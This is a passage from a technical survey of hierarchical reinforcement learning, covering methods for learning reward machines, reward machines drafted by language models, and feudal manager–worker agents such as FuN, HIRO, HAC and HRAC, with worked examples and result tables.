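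The shared descriptions also help with new machines. CRM trains a policy for the machine states it is given, and Toro Icarte and colleagues didn't know how to make such a policy work on a machine it hadn't been trained on. In a demonstration by Creus Castanver and colleagues, an agent trained on two tasks completed a third without further training. The third task combined subgoals with familiar descriptions, so the agent had to use known skills under a new machine but didn't have to learn any new ones.

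## Learning reward machines and composing them into hierarchies

The training methods described so far start from a supplied reward machine. Without one, the agent can try to infer a machine from its own episodes. It records each episode's events and rewards in order, as a trace, and looks for a machine that would have output the same rewards. If identical histories earn identical rewards, a machine with a separate state for every recorded history will always fit, but it only stores the data and doesn't predict rewards for new histories. Most methods therefore look for a small machine.

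### Four traces and three states

Suppose an agent in the office has recorded four episodes. The table leaves out steps without events because we assume they don't change the machine's state.

| Trace | Events | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | office | 0 |
| 2 | coffee, office | 0, 0 |
| 3 | mail, office | 0, 0 |
| 4 | coffee, mail, office | 0, 0, 1 |

No machine with two states (not counting a terminal one) can output these rewards. Reaching the office earns a reward after "coffee, mail", but not at the start, after coffee alone or after mail alone. The machine's state after "coffee, mail" must therefore differ from its state in the other three situations. With only two states, the machine must be in u₀ in all three. Then coffee leaves the machine in u₀, and so does mail, so it is still in u₀ after "coffee, mail" and gives no reward in trace 4.

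Three states are enough for this reward machine. Getting coffee moves it from u₀ to u₁, getting mail moves it from u₁ to u₂, and reaching the office in u₂ gives a reward of 1. All other events leave the state unchanged.

But another three-state machine also fits. In it, either item moves the machine from u₀ to u₁, and either item moves it from u₁ to u₂. The two machines give different rewards for "mail, coffee, office", which the agent hasn't tried. Suppose the agent tries it and gets a reward of 1. That rules out the machine that requires coffee first. The other machine still fits, even though it would also reward an agent for fetching coffee twice. If the real task is to bring one of each in either order, the correct machine has four states. A method that looks for the smallest machine will keep returning one with three states until the agent has tried something like "coffee, coffee, office"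 and received no reward.

A program can quickly check a proposed machine by running the traces through it, but finding the smallest machine that fits them is NP-hard. With n states and k possible labels, there are n^(nk) ways to draw the transitions, which is 64 for two states and three labels, 19,683 for three states and three labels, and about 5 × 10⁴⁶ for six states and ten labels. A large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a search hard, but here the choices also constrain one another. If a solver puts two histories in the same state, every continuation must earn the same reward after both, and a conflict may appear only many events later. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023) reports that methods for learning minimal machines scale poorly as the number of states grows.

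### Predicting the next event

The smallest machine that fits the rewards may be useless to the agent. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021) show this in *Learning Reward Machines* with an environment of three rooms joined by a hallway, where the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or blue room. The agent gets a reward of 1 for eating the cookie and can then press the button again. A machine with a single state reproduces every reward by outputting 1 when the agent eats a cookie. But it doesn't record that the agent has just found the green room empty, which the agent needs to know to go to the blue room.

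One alternative is to look for the machine whose best policy earns the most reward, but that would mean training a policy for every candidate. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead look for the machine that best predicts the next label, where a label is the set of events true at one step. With a limit on the number of states, they minimise

Σ log |N(u, σ)|

The sum runs over every step of every trace. N(u, σ) is the set of labels that ever came next in the traces when the machine was in state u and the current label was σ. A machine scores well if few different labels follow each pair (u, σ).

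Suppose the agent is in the hallway. With the one-state machine, five labels can come next: the orange room, or the green or blue room with or without a cookie. The penalty for this step is log 5, or about 1.61. A four-state machine can record that there is no cookie, one in an unknown room, one in the green room, or one in the blue room. If its state means "cookie in the blue room", only three labels can follow (orange room, green room without a cookie, blue room with one), and the penalty falls to log 3, or about 1.10.

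Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine perfect if the current observation, machine state and action predict the next observation and reward as well as the whole history does. They prove that the best policy with a perfect machine is also the best policy for the original problem. They also prove that a perfect machine within the size limit minimises the objective, given unlimited traces from an agent that keeps trying every action. But the objective depends only on which labels are possible, not on how likely they are, so a low score doesn't guarantee that a machine is perfect.

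To shrink the search, they merged the traces into a prefix tree, in which traces that begin the same way share a branch, and then assigned a machine state to each node. Local search, which improves a candidate machine through small changes, worked best of the solvers they tried. The agent learned its machine and policy together, and in three partially observable environments it significantly outperformed deep reinforcement learning methods that used recurrent neural networks as memory.

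Counterfactual updates can introduce errors in such environments. If the agent finds a cookie in the green room, the usual method also updates the estimates for the state that means "cookie in the blue room", even though that step could not have happened in that state.

### Learning from counterexamples

If the agent can observe the whole environment state, the machine only has to output the right rewards, so it makes more sense to look for the smallest one. JIRP (Xu et al., 2020) does this with a constraint solver. The agent trains with its current machine until it records a counterexample, which is a trace whose rewards differ from the machine's output. The solver then finds the smallest machine that fits all the counterexamples so far, and the agent resumes training. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) extends this method.

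In the office example, suppose the agent starts with a machine that never gives a reward. Trace 4 contradicts it. The smallest machine that fits trace 4 has one state and rewards every visit to the office, which trace 1 contradicts. The solver may next return a two-state machine in which coffee unlocks the reward, which trace 2 contradicts. A two-state machine in which mail unlocks the reward fits these three traces, but trace 3 contradicts it, so the solver needs three states. The solver receives only traces that contradict the current machine, so it usually works on far fewer traces than the agent has recorded.

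Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use ILASP, an inductive logic programming system that looks for logical rules that explain a set of examples. The examples are three kinds of trace. A goal trace must end in the machine's accepting state, and a dead-end trace, such as one in which the agent breaks a decoration, must end in its rejecting state. An incomplete trace must end in neither. If no machine of the current size fits, the system adds a state and tries again.

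The rules let ILASP put a formula on an arrow where other learners need a separate arrow for every label. For example, a task might be to touch a red ball and then a green one in a box with balls of six colours. The agent may touch several balls at once, so "red" is true in 32 different labels, one for each combination of the other five colours, and so is "green". A learner without formulas therefore needs 64 arrows for this task instead of two.

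These methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it looks for | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Toro Icarte and colleagues | The machine that best predicts the next label | A limit on the number of states, and traces that cover what can happen |
| Xu and colleagues | The smallest machine that reproduces the rewards | Rewards without noise |
| Furelos-Blanco and colleagues | The smallest machine that sorts the traces correctly | A signal for success and failure, and a reward of 1 for success only |

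All three also need a fixed list of event symbols and a labelling function that detects them.

### Noisy rewards

Corazza and colleagues consider a mining task in which the agent picks up equipment, digs up gold or platinum, and sells it at a market where prices vary. The same sequence of events might earn 0.95 in one episode and 1 in the next. A reward machine outputs a fixed number for each sequence, so no machine fits both episodes. If the episodes also differ in some irrelevant event, a solver can fit both by adding states that only record noise.

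In a stochastic reward machine, each arrow has a probability distribution over rewards instead of a number. The learner must be given in advance a bound ε on how far a reward can stray from its average, which might come from a sensor's specifications. A trace is consistent with the machine if every reward is within ε of the average on its arrow. With ε = 0.1, an average of 1 fits both 0.95 and 1, so the solver doesn't have to add a state to account for the two episodes. The learner needs only the averages, because two machines with the same average rewards have the same optimal policies.

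The method can fail if the noise on one arrow hides the difference between two averages. Corazza and colleagues give the example of one reward spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.2 and another spread evenly between 0 and 1. ε has to be 0.5 to cover the wider range, so a single average of 0.5 is consistent with every reward from either arrow, although the true averages are 0.15 and 0.5. Assuming this doesn't happen, their algorithm converges to an optimal policy in the limit. In two case studies, it did better than learners that ignore noise and a simpler method that tries to average the noise out.

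### Learning from another agent's behaviour

When there are no rewards to record but an expert already performs the task, inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the expert's behaviour. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) applies this idea to reward machines, with a patrol through a grid of rooms as an example. When the event labels are known, a solver first finds the machine's states and transitions, and inverse reinforcement learning then fills in the rewards.

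*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes the labels too. The method uses only the environment states the expert passes through and the probability of each action the expert might take, so it must infer the labelling function as well as the machine. In the five-square corridor, an expert that has just started at square 3 tends to go left, towards the coffee, but one that has walked from 3 to 1 and back tends to go right, towards the office. Since the square is the same, the machine must be in different states after these two histories, and each such pair of histories becomes a constraint for a solver.

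Shehab and colleagues prove that if the environment has |S| states and the machine has at most m, any machine that satisfies the constraints from histories of up to |S|m² steps also satisfies those from all longer histories. For the corridor and two machine states, that is 5 × 2² = 20 steps. Because 20 moves left or right can still make about a million sequences, they also developed a version that obtains longer trajectories only a few at a time. They demonstrated the method on several grid worlds. It requires the environment's transition probabilities, and in practice someone would have to estimate the expert's action probabilities from recorded behaviour.

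Even complete knowledge of the expert's behaviour may not determine the machine, because different machines can make the same policy optimal. For instance, splitting one stage into two identical states changes the machine but not the optimal policy. Shehab and colleagues therefore aim only for a machine that explains the behaviour with as few states as possible.

### Machines written by language models

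A designer who can describe the task in words may not need any traces. In work by Creus Castanyer and colleagues, one language model drafts the machine and the code for its labelling function, another criticises the draft, and they repeat this for several rounds. A person can approve the result or ask for corrections, but this step is optional. In a test of open models of various sizes on 1,000 grid tasks, larger models were much more likely to produce a fully correct specification. Some models were better at one part than another. Mistral-Small, for example, wrote valid machines more reliably than correct labelling code. But a language model judged correctness, so these scores could include its mistakes.

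Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, compared machines written by a language model with ones written by experts. They gave the model, Gemma-4-31B, descriptions of 12 tasks, such as picking up a red, a green and a blue box in that order. The model first listed the events the tasks required, then wrote a small machine for each part of a task, and these machines were combined into one. Over ten runs per task, 114 of the 120 machines behaved exactly like the expert's on every sequence of events. The other six were malformed, which is fairly harmless because a program can detect it. When the model received the expert's list of events, all 120 machines were correct.

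The descriptions stated the required order explicitly, so this mainly tested translation. A request such as "bring me coffee and the mail" leaves more unspecified, including whether the courier may make two trips. Parac and colleagues also trained agents on the 12 tasks, with success rates between 53% and 100%, but those agents used the expert-written machines, so the rates don't measure how well agents learn from machines the model wrote. The Minecraft-like and robot-arm results of Creus Castanyer and colleagues are better evidence of that, because their agents trained on machines written by a language model.

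A well-formed reward machine for the wrong task is harder to catch than a malformed one, because an agent can learn to satisfy it perfectly. If the environment has its own reward, a designer can run recorded traces through the machine and look for places where the two rewards disagree, as the learners in the previous sections do; if it doesn't, someone has to check the machine by reading it.

### Machines that call other machines

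Learning a reward machine for a long task is difficult partly because a single machine has to represent every stage separately, even when the same sequence of stages occurs several times. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues address this with hierarchies of reward machines, in which one machine can call another as a subroutine. An arrow can be labelled with the name of another machine as well as a condition, and the calling machine moves along the arrow when the other machine reaches its accepting state. An ordinary arrow calls a trivial machine that accepts immediately.

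In a grid modelled on Minecraft, for example, making a book requires paper and leather, in either order, and then one more event. Making paper takes two events in sequence, and so does making leather. The top machine, or root, handles the book and calls separate machines for paper and leather. A successful episode might go like this:

1. The agent triggers the first event for paper. The root calls the paper machine, which moves to its second state. A call stack records which state the root should move to when the call ends.
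2. The agent triggers the second event for paper. The paper machine accepts, the call comes off the stack, and the root moves to the state for "has paper".
3. The agent makes leather in the same way, through a call to the leather machine, and the root moves to the state for "has both".
4. The agent triggers the last event, and the root accepts.

If the first events for paper and leather happened in the same step, the root could call either machine. The designer or learner prevents this by adding a condition to one of the arrows, for example that the root calls the paper machine only if the first event for leather is absent. If any machine in the hierarchy reaches a rejecting state, the whole task fails.

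Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that every such hierarchy is equivalent to a single flat machine, which accepts and rejects the same traces. A hierarchy can therefore express only tasks that an ordinary reward machine can also express. Hierarchies use a stack, but unlike the stack that gives pushdown reward machines their extra expressive power, it can't grow without limit. No machine in a hierarchy may call itself, directly or through other machines, so each machine appears on the stack at most once.

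However, the flat machine can be exponentially larger. Suppose the lowest machine requires two deliveries, and each machine above it calls the one below twice. Each machine needs two states besides its accepting state, so ten levels need 20. Together they require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deliveries, and a flat machine needs a state for each number of deliveries from 0 to 1,023. The hierarchy's call stack still has to distinguish all 1,024 points the agent can be at in the task. The hierarchy saves work because it leaves less to specify or infer, and because the agent can reuse one delivery policy at every point.

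To train an agent on a hierarchy, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues treat each call as an option. The option for an ordinary arrow selects single actions, while the option for a call selects among the options of the machine it calls. If an event starts a different call from the one the agent chose, the agent drops its current option and follows the machine. The agent optimises each subtask separately, so the result is at best recursively optimal. As in the example of the two coffee machines, a choice that is good for one subtask may be poor for the whole task.

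With hand-written machines, agents learned the harder crafting tasks faster from a hierarchy than from an equivalent flat machine. Learning with counterfactual updates on the flat machine was slower still, because the reward came only at the end of the task. On a simpler task, making a bucket of milk, the hierarchy gave no clear advantage. It also helped less in environments without dead ends, because a poor choice of option could still lead to the goal.

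### Learning a hierarchy level by level

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also had agents learn the hierarchies themselves. The crafting grid had 13 tasks on four levels: seven simple ones such as making paper, three that build on those, two that combine lower-level tasks, and making a cake at the top. The agent starts with the lowest level and moves up when it performs well enough on every task so far. For each new task, it first collects some successful traces and gives the shortest to ILASP, which learns a root machine that can call any machine from the levels below. Later counterexamples trigger revisions. When the agent began with just one successful trace, and so could not select short ones, learning exceeded the two-hour limit in every version of the crafting grid.

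For the milk bucket, a two-level task, the average learning times were:

| Learner | Type of machine | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Furelos-Blanco and colleagues | Hierarchy | 1.5 |
| Furelos-Blanco and colleagues | Flat | 3.2 |
| JIRP | Flat | 17.1 |
| DeepSynth | Flat | 325.6 |
| Toro Icarte and colleagues | Flat | 347.5 |

Only the top two rows isolate the effect of the hierarchy, because they use the same learner. The hierarchy roughly halved the time, but the 1.5 seconds cover only the root machine, since the agent had already learned the machine for an empty bucket. The larger differences come mostly from the learners' objectives. JIRP and the flat version of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' learner found the same machine, with four states and three arrows. DeepSynth, which also tries to predict the next label, produced machines with about 13 states and 93 arrows. In this grid the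 agent can meet almost any event at any time, so there is little to predict, and learners that predict labels fit coincidences in the traces. But in the cookie environment, the smallest machine was useless. The better objective therefore depends on whether past events limit what can happen next.

The advantage of the hierarchy was much clearer on harder tasks. The agent took a few minutes at most to learn hierarchies for crafting a book, a book with a quill, and a cake, but learning a useful flat machine for any of them was infeasible. In the box of coloured balls, every flat learner ran out of time on tasks that combine two colour sequences, while learning a hierarchy for them took a few seconds. Excluding policy training, learning the hierarchies for all 13 crafting tasks took 17 to 27 minutes on average, depending on the grid.

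The options from lower levels also helped the agent find its first successes on a new task. An agent that picks learned options at random keeps completing subtasks that the new task may need, while one that explores with single actions rarely gets far from its starting point. In a four-room grid with lava, collecting the successful traces for the milk bucket took 128.1 times as many episodes with single actions as with options. The ratio was 53.1 in an open grid with lava and 10.1 for the coloured balls with dead ends. The options made less difference without dead ends, because episodes could last 1,000 steps and the agent often met the right events by chance.

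A growing library of machines slows learning, because ILASP's search has to include every machine that the new root might call. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues limited the library to the machines that each task needed, learning in the crafting grid was five to seven times faster. An agent with hundreds of learned tasks would need to select the relevant machines itself, a problem they leave to future work.

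The method also needs much help from the designer, who must choose tasks that build on one another and tell the agent each task's level. This already reveals much of the hierarchy's shape. All tasks must share the same dead ends, and the agent must complete each task at least once before it can learn a machine for it. The event symbols must be known. The labels must also be correct, because a single false label can turn a successful trace into a counterexample to the right machine. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) relaxes this requirement.

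## Managers that set goals and workers paid for reaching them

An agent that learns a hierarchy of reward machines still needs someone to name the events and sort the tasks into levels, but a feudal hierarchy needs neither. The designer chooses a space of possible goals, such as the regions of a maze or the positions of a robot, and the manager learns from the task reward which goal to set in each situation. As Murphy notes, the worker's policy takes the goal as an input, so the manager can choose from that space instead of a finite list of options.

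### The maze and its levels

Dayan and Hinton split a square maze into quarters and kept quartering each region down to single squares. Each region has a manager. A manager can order the level below to move north, south, east or west into the next region, or to search for the goal inside the current one. The top level can only order a search, because it has no neighbouring region, and the bottom level can only move. Each manager keeps Q-values for its commands, which depend on the command from above and on the agent's location at the next finer level.

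Dayan and Hinton reward workers for obeying even mistaken commands, a principle they call reward hiding. A worker that disobeys gets no reward, even if its move happens to achieve what its manager had been told to do. The second principle, information hiding, limits each manager to the level of detail at which it makes its own choices. In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the top manager distinguishes four quarters instead of 1,024 squares. It receives no information about how the levels below carry out its commands, only about whether they succeeded and at what cost.

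When a move takes the agent into a new region at a given level, the Q-values at that level change according to the length of the path, but only if every lower level carried out its command. Otherwise, a manager could learn that a command works even though the worker ignored it. Commands also need a time limit because some are impossible to complete, such as searching for the goal in the wrong region.

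In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal agent was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first but then learned to find the goal much more quickly. It wasted many early moves on impossible commands and on searches in the wrong place. Later it could explore better, because one high-level command could send it straight to another part of the maze. The pattern was similar after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, since the lower levels had already learned how to get around. In more complex mazes, the feudal agent overtook Q-learning after fewer trials. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune the learning parameters and advise caution in interpreting the results.

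The workers had to learn every command, including ones that no good route uses. That is inefficient for a single fixed goal but useful when goals change. Information hiding causes a more serious problem. Suppose a wall divides a quarter so that the agent can leave southwards only from its western half. Whether "go south" succeeds then depends on which half the agent is in, but the manager's state records only the quarter. The task is therefore non-Markov for the manager, which Dayan and Hinton acknowledge can make it insoluble.

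### Directions as goals

The maze came with a natural division into regions, but a video game doesn't. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, had the manager learn its own state space. In their agent, FuN, a neural network turns the screen into a list of numbers sₜ, and the manager outputs a direction gₜ in the space of such lists. The worker's reward measures how closely the agent's recent movement matches the recent goals:

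rᴵₜ = (1/c) Σᵢ₌₁ᶜ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ)

The horizon c was 10 steps. The cosine is 1 for movement in the goal's direction, 0 for movement at right angles to it and −1 for movement in the opposite direction. If the goal is (1, 0) and the state changes by (3, 4), the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. A change of (0.3, 0.4) also gives 0.6, because the length of the movement doesn't affect the cosine. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a worker can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point, and because the same direction can be useful in many places.

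The manager learns only from the task reward. Its goal changes in the direction

(Rₜ − Vₜ) ∇cos(sₜ₊c − sₜ, gₜ)

where Rₜ is the return and Vₜ is the manager's estimate of it. If the return was better than expected, the update turns the goal towards the direction in which the agent actually moved over the next c steps. If it was worse, the update turns the goal away. Suppose the goal was (1, 0), the agent moved by (0, 1), and the return was higher than expected. The manager then becomes more likely to ask for (0, 1) in that situation, although it hadn't asked for it this time. The rule ignores the worker's individual actions and relies on the worker learning to follow its goals.

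FuN's worker is only partly feudal, because it maximises R + αRᴵ, where R is its return from the task reward, Rᴵ is its return from the manager's reward, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a course of action that earns 1 from the manager and nothing from the task is worth 0.5 to the worker, so it will disobey the manager if another course earns more than 0.5 from the task alone. When Vezhnevets and colleagues removed the task reward from the worker, the agent did worse than the full version but better than their other simplified versions. Higher values of α went with higher scores in Gravitar and Amidar, but in other games the best value could be lower.

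Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which rewards are rare. FuN solved the first room in under 200 million training steps and later scored up to 2,600 points. An agent with a recurrent network but no hierarchy took over 300 million steps to solve the first room and then made no further progress until about 900 million. FuN also did much better in several other games, but the agent without a hierarchy matched it in Hero and Space Invaders and beat it in Seaquest, Breakout and Alien. The learning curves average the five best of 100 runs with random settings, so they show how each method performs when well tuned.

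### Changes of state as goals

A learned goal space has little meaning at the start of training, and so neither does a reward based on it. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by using the agent's raw observations. In their method, HIRO, the manager chooses a goal every c steps, which is a desired change in the state. The worker's reward after each step is the negative distance to the target:

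r = −‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖

Between the manager's decisions, the program updates the goal to the change that is still needed:

gₜ₊₁ = sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁

Suppose the state is a position in the plane and c = 3. The agent is at (2, 1) and the manager sets the goal (3, 4), so the target is (5, 5).

| Step | Move | New position | Goal carried forward | Worker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | (1, 3) | −3.16 |
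| 2 | (1, 1) | (5, 3) | (0, 2) | −2 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (5, 4) | (0, 1) | −1 |

If the goal had stayed at (3, 4) after the first step, the target would have moved from (5, 5) to (7, 6). After the third step, the manager discards what remains of the goal and sets a new one. If the agent picked up an apple worth 1 on the way, only the manager receives that reward. It stores the starting position (2, 1), the goal (3, 4), the task reward of 1 and the final position (5, 4).

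Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. In Ant Maze, it walks round a U-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, it has to walk round a block and push it aside, because walking straight ahead pushes the block into its path. In Ant Fall, it has to push a block into a gap and cross over it. The best policies from 10 million training steps succeeded in 99%, 92% and 66% of attempts on these tasks, respectively, averaged over ten runs. An agent without a hierarchy made almost no progress. A version with FuN's main components failed on all three tasks, but Nachum and colleagues had to rebuild those components from the published description. They also left out the manager's special memory because the tasks were fully observed.

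### Learning from a worker that keeps changing

A goal such as "move by (3, 4)" is one of the manager's actions. Q-learning assumes that an action taken in a given state leads to each next state with a fixed probability, but the result of this action depends on the worker, which is still learning. Early in training, the goal may have no consistent effect. Later it may take the agent from (2, 1) to (5, 4), and later still to the intended (5, 5). This makes the manager's learning problem non-stationary. The worker also explores by varying its actions at random, which further changes where a goal leads.

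The manager's old records therefore become misleading. The manager also can't tell whether a bad result means that the goal was wrong or that the worker couldn't yet reach it, as Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019) point out in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*.

In the feudal maze, managers ignored moves in which a lower level had disobeyed. That rule works for a small set of commands, but with continuous goals a worker almost never lands exactly on the target, so the rule would discard nearly every move.

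#### Relabelling past goals

HIRO keeps the old records but changes the goals in them. For each record, it looks for a goal g̃ that would have made the current worker likely to take the recorded actions. Since the worker's actions vary randomly around its preferred action μ(s, g), this means choosing the goal with the smallest value of

Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖²

where g̃ᵢ is the candidate goal carried forward to step i. The program tries ten candidates: the original goal, the change that actually occurred, and eight random goals near that change.

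In the example, suppose the worker's actions are its moves, and that after more training it prefers to cover half the remaining distance at each step. The recorded moves were (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 1). Three of the candidates compare as follows:

| Candidate goal | Source | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | Original goal | 1.75 |
| (3, 3) | Change that occurred | 1.00 |
| (4, 3) | Random candidate | 0.75 |

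Of these three, HIRO would pick (4, 3), although the agent never moved by that amount. The record now describes what the current worker would probably do if the manager set the goal (4, 3).

In HIRO's tests, agents without relabelling did quite well on the easier tasks, but relabelling helped significantly on Ant Push and Ant Fall. Another way to remove the problem is to train the worker first and freeze it. This did better on a simpler task of gathering apples but worse on the harder navigation tasks, where the worker needs to learn new movements as the agent reaches new places.

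#### Hindsight goals

Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, train each manager as if the levels below it were already perfect. Their method, Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), uses target states as goals and gives each level up to H attempts to reach its target. A manager receives −1 for each goal it sets until the agent reaches the manager's own target, and 0 when it does. HAC stores three kinds of record:

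- In a hindsight action record, the state the agent reached replaces the one the manager asked for. In the example, the manager asked for (5, 5) and the agent reached (5, 4), so the record treats (5, 4) as the manager's request. A perfect worker would have produced the same result.
- A hindsight goal record applies hindsight replay, described earlier, to the level's own target, so that at least one record contains a success.
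- In a subgoal test, which happens on a random share of occasions, the lower levels act without exploratory variation. If they miss the goal, the manager receives a penalty of −H.

The tests are necessary because hindsight records include only places the agent has reached. Without the tests, the manager could overestimate the value of a distant goal and keep choosing it, because no record would show that the goal was out of reach.

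Levy and colleagues found that a two-level version of HAC significantly outperformed HIRO on three simulated robot tasks. They argue that HIRO evaluates goals under the current worker, so its manager may learn little until the worker's behaviour has stabilised. But HAC, unlike HIRO, also uses hindsight goals at both levels, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the manager's records are corrected. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared relabelling methods more directly on Ant Maze. HIRO's and HAC's methods both led to faster learning than no relabelling, and HIRO's did better than HAC's. That result comes from one environment and a few runs, so neither method has a clear general advantage.

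#### Goals within the worker's reach

A designer can also restrict which goals the manager can set. *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced HRAC, which keeps goals within about k steps of the agent. A network trained on recorded trajectories estimates which states are that close. *Adjacency constraint for efficient hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2021) found that in Ant Maze, HRAC set far fewer impossible goals, such as points inside walls, than HIRO did.

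Kreidieh and colleagues instead add the worker's expected return, multiplied by a small weight, to what the manager maximises, so the manager does better when it sets goals the worker can achieve. In a task of gathering apples and avoiding bombs, their agents reached a return of 4.10, compared with 3.04 for the same hierarchy without the added term. The worker's behaviour also changed less during training. The weight has to be small, between 0.005 and 0.02 in their main experiments, because larger weights slowed or stopped learning.

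A goal can be reachable but unreliable. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) gives the example of a narrow doorway and a nearby hallway junction. The worker can reach both, but the outcome can be more predictable when the goal is the junction. The method trains a network to predict a probability distribution over where the agent will be c steps after the manager sets a goal. The distribution's spread, Ψ, is the sum of the variances of its coordinates, and the manager's potential is −βΨ, where β is a positive weight. The manager receives the task reward plus the change in this potential from one decision to the next, so its reward rises as the predicted outcomes become more certain.

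Srivastava and Jerath present this as potential-based shaping, which adds rewards without changing the best policies. The basic guarantee applies to potentials that depend only on the state. Here the potential also depends on the manager's goal, so the rewards added over an episode can depend on which goal the manager chose first, and the guarantee doesn't directly apply.

They added the method to HRAC and trained each agent for 5 million steps, with five runs per task. The table gives the share of successful episodes, with standard errors:

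| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 0.374 ± 0.054 | 0.059 ± 0.059 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |
| Ant Push | 0.186 ± 0.107 | 0.134 ± 0.101 | 0.180 ± 0.180 |
| Ant Maze | 0.827 ± 0.024 | 0.790 ± 0.067 | 0.832 ± 0.039 |

Only the gain on Ant Fall is clear. Srivastava and Jerath attribute it to the block, which the robot has to place precisely, so small differences in approach lead to very different outcomes. In Ant Maze, the outcomes are predictable anyway. The HIRO scores on Ant Fall and Ant Push are far below the 66% and 92% in HIRO's own paper, which come from training for twice as long and taking the best policy from each run. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the penalty helps HRAC on Ant Fall than that S3 is the best method overall.

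A preference for certainty might also favour goals that keep the agent in place, since a robot that barely moves is easy to predict. In Ant Push, however, Srivastava and Jerath found that the robot kept moving towards its goals as training went on, and ended up less often in the area from which it could push the block the wrong way.

### Why hierarchy helps

Like options, managers can't improve on the best policy over single actions when the agent observes the full state. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, asked why hierarchy still produces large gains in experiments. Hierarchy might make learning easier, because the manager makes fewer decisions per episode, or because the value of a position is simpler to learn than the value of a set of joint forces. It might also improve exploration, because the robot pursues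 the same goal for several steps, or because random goals take it to more places than random forces do.

They used Ant Maze, Ant Push and two tasks in which the robot pushes a small block to a target. To separate learning from exploration, they trained a "shadow" agent with no hierarchy alongside HIRO. Its training experience was 70% its own and 30% HIRO's. If goals made learning easier, the shadow agent should have fallen behind even with good data. It performed about as well as HIRO on every task except Ant Maze, where it did slightly worse. It needed multi-step rewards to do this, so each update used the total reward over several steps (three worked best) instead of one. An ordinary agent that used multi-step rewards without HIRO's experience made almost no progress.

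Nachum and colleagues then tried two ways to reproduce the exploration without a manager. Explore & Exploit trains one policy for the task and another to reach random positions, and switches between them at random during training. Switching Ensemble trains five policies for the task and switches among them. Of the four tasks, Explore & Exploit matched HIRO on all except pushing a block through a maze, and Switching Ensemble matched it on all except Ant Push. Both methods generally did better when they kept to one policy for several steps before switching.

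These results suggest that the gain on these tasks came mainly from exploration and, to a lesser extent, from multi-step rewards. Goals could still be useful, since Explore & Exploit trains a policy to reach positions and works only because someone chose positions as a suitable goal space. Separate networks also helped, since HIRO and both alternatives did worse when their policies shared one network. The study covered only managers that decide at fixed intervals, and it didn't test whether a hierarchy helps an agent transfer what it has learned to a new task.

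Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found that learned options brought the first successes on a new task much sooner, which is consistent with the exploration account. But their experiment measured only exploration, so it can't show how much of the overall gain is due to exploration.

Levy and colleagues offer a different explanation, that each level learns faster because it solves only a short problem. Their three-level agents outperformed two-level ones on every task. But an extra level also changes how the agent explores, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right. Vezhnevets and colleagues provide some evidence of transfer. They trained FuN on Atari games with every action repeated four times, then continued training without the repetition. The transferred agent did significantly better than agents trained from scratch and a transferred agent without a hierarchy. FuN's manager could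 keep much of what it had learned because the same directions were still useful, even though the worker needed more actions to follow them.

### The coffee task without an automaton

A HIRO manager can set goals that no designer listed in advance, such as a particular position and posture for a robot. But it chooses them from the current state alone, so it has no record of the task's stage unless the state contains one. In Srivastava and Jerath's version of Ant Fall, the observations include the position of the block, which shows whether the robot has built its bridge. In the coffee task, a state that contains only the agent's position doesn't show the stage.

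In the five-square corridor, with coffee at square 1 and the office at square 5, suppose the manager sets a goal every two steps. From square 3, it sets a goal of −2, and the agent gets the coffee. If the manager sets only goals the worker can reach in time, the largest move it can set from square 1 is +2, which takes the agent back to square 3 with the coffee. This is the same state as before, so a deterministic manager sets −2 again, and the agent goes back and forth forever.

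If the manager sets a goal every four steps instead, and the worker can stand still, the delivery succeeds. The worker reaches the coffee in two steps and waits for two more. The manager then sets the goal +4, and the agent passes square 3 before the manager's next decision. Delivery takes eight steps instead of six. The current goal acts as memory, as a running option did in the earlier example, but only until the manager decides again. Whether this works depends on the length of the corridor and the interval between decisions, which have nothing to do with the rule that coffee comes first.

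The two-state reward machine for the coffee task works for a corridor of any length, but unlike the HIRO manager, it requires the designer to know the task's stages and supply a labelling function.

FuN's manager has a recurrent network, so it could learn to remember the coffee. In one of Vezhnevets and colleagues' memory tests, the agent ran repeatedly through a T-shaped maze with an object in each arm and had to remember which object gave a reward. In another, it had to find a hidden platform in a pool, return to it from new starting points, and search again when the platform moved in the next episode. FuN learned faster and reached higher rewards than the recurrent agent without a hierarchy. After finding the platform in the pool, it searched along a circle at the right distance from the centre.

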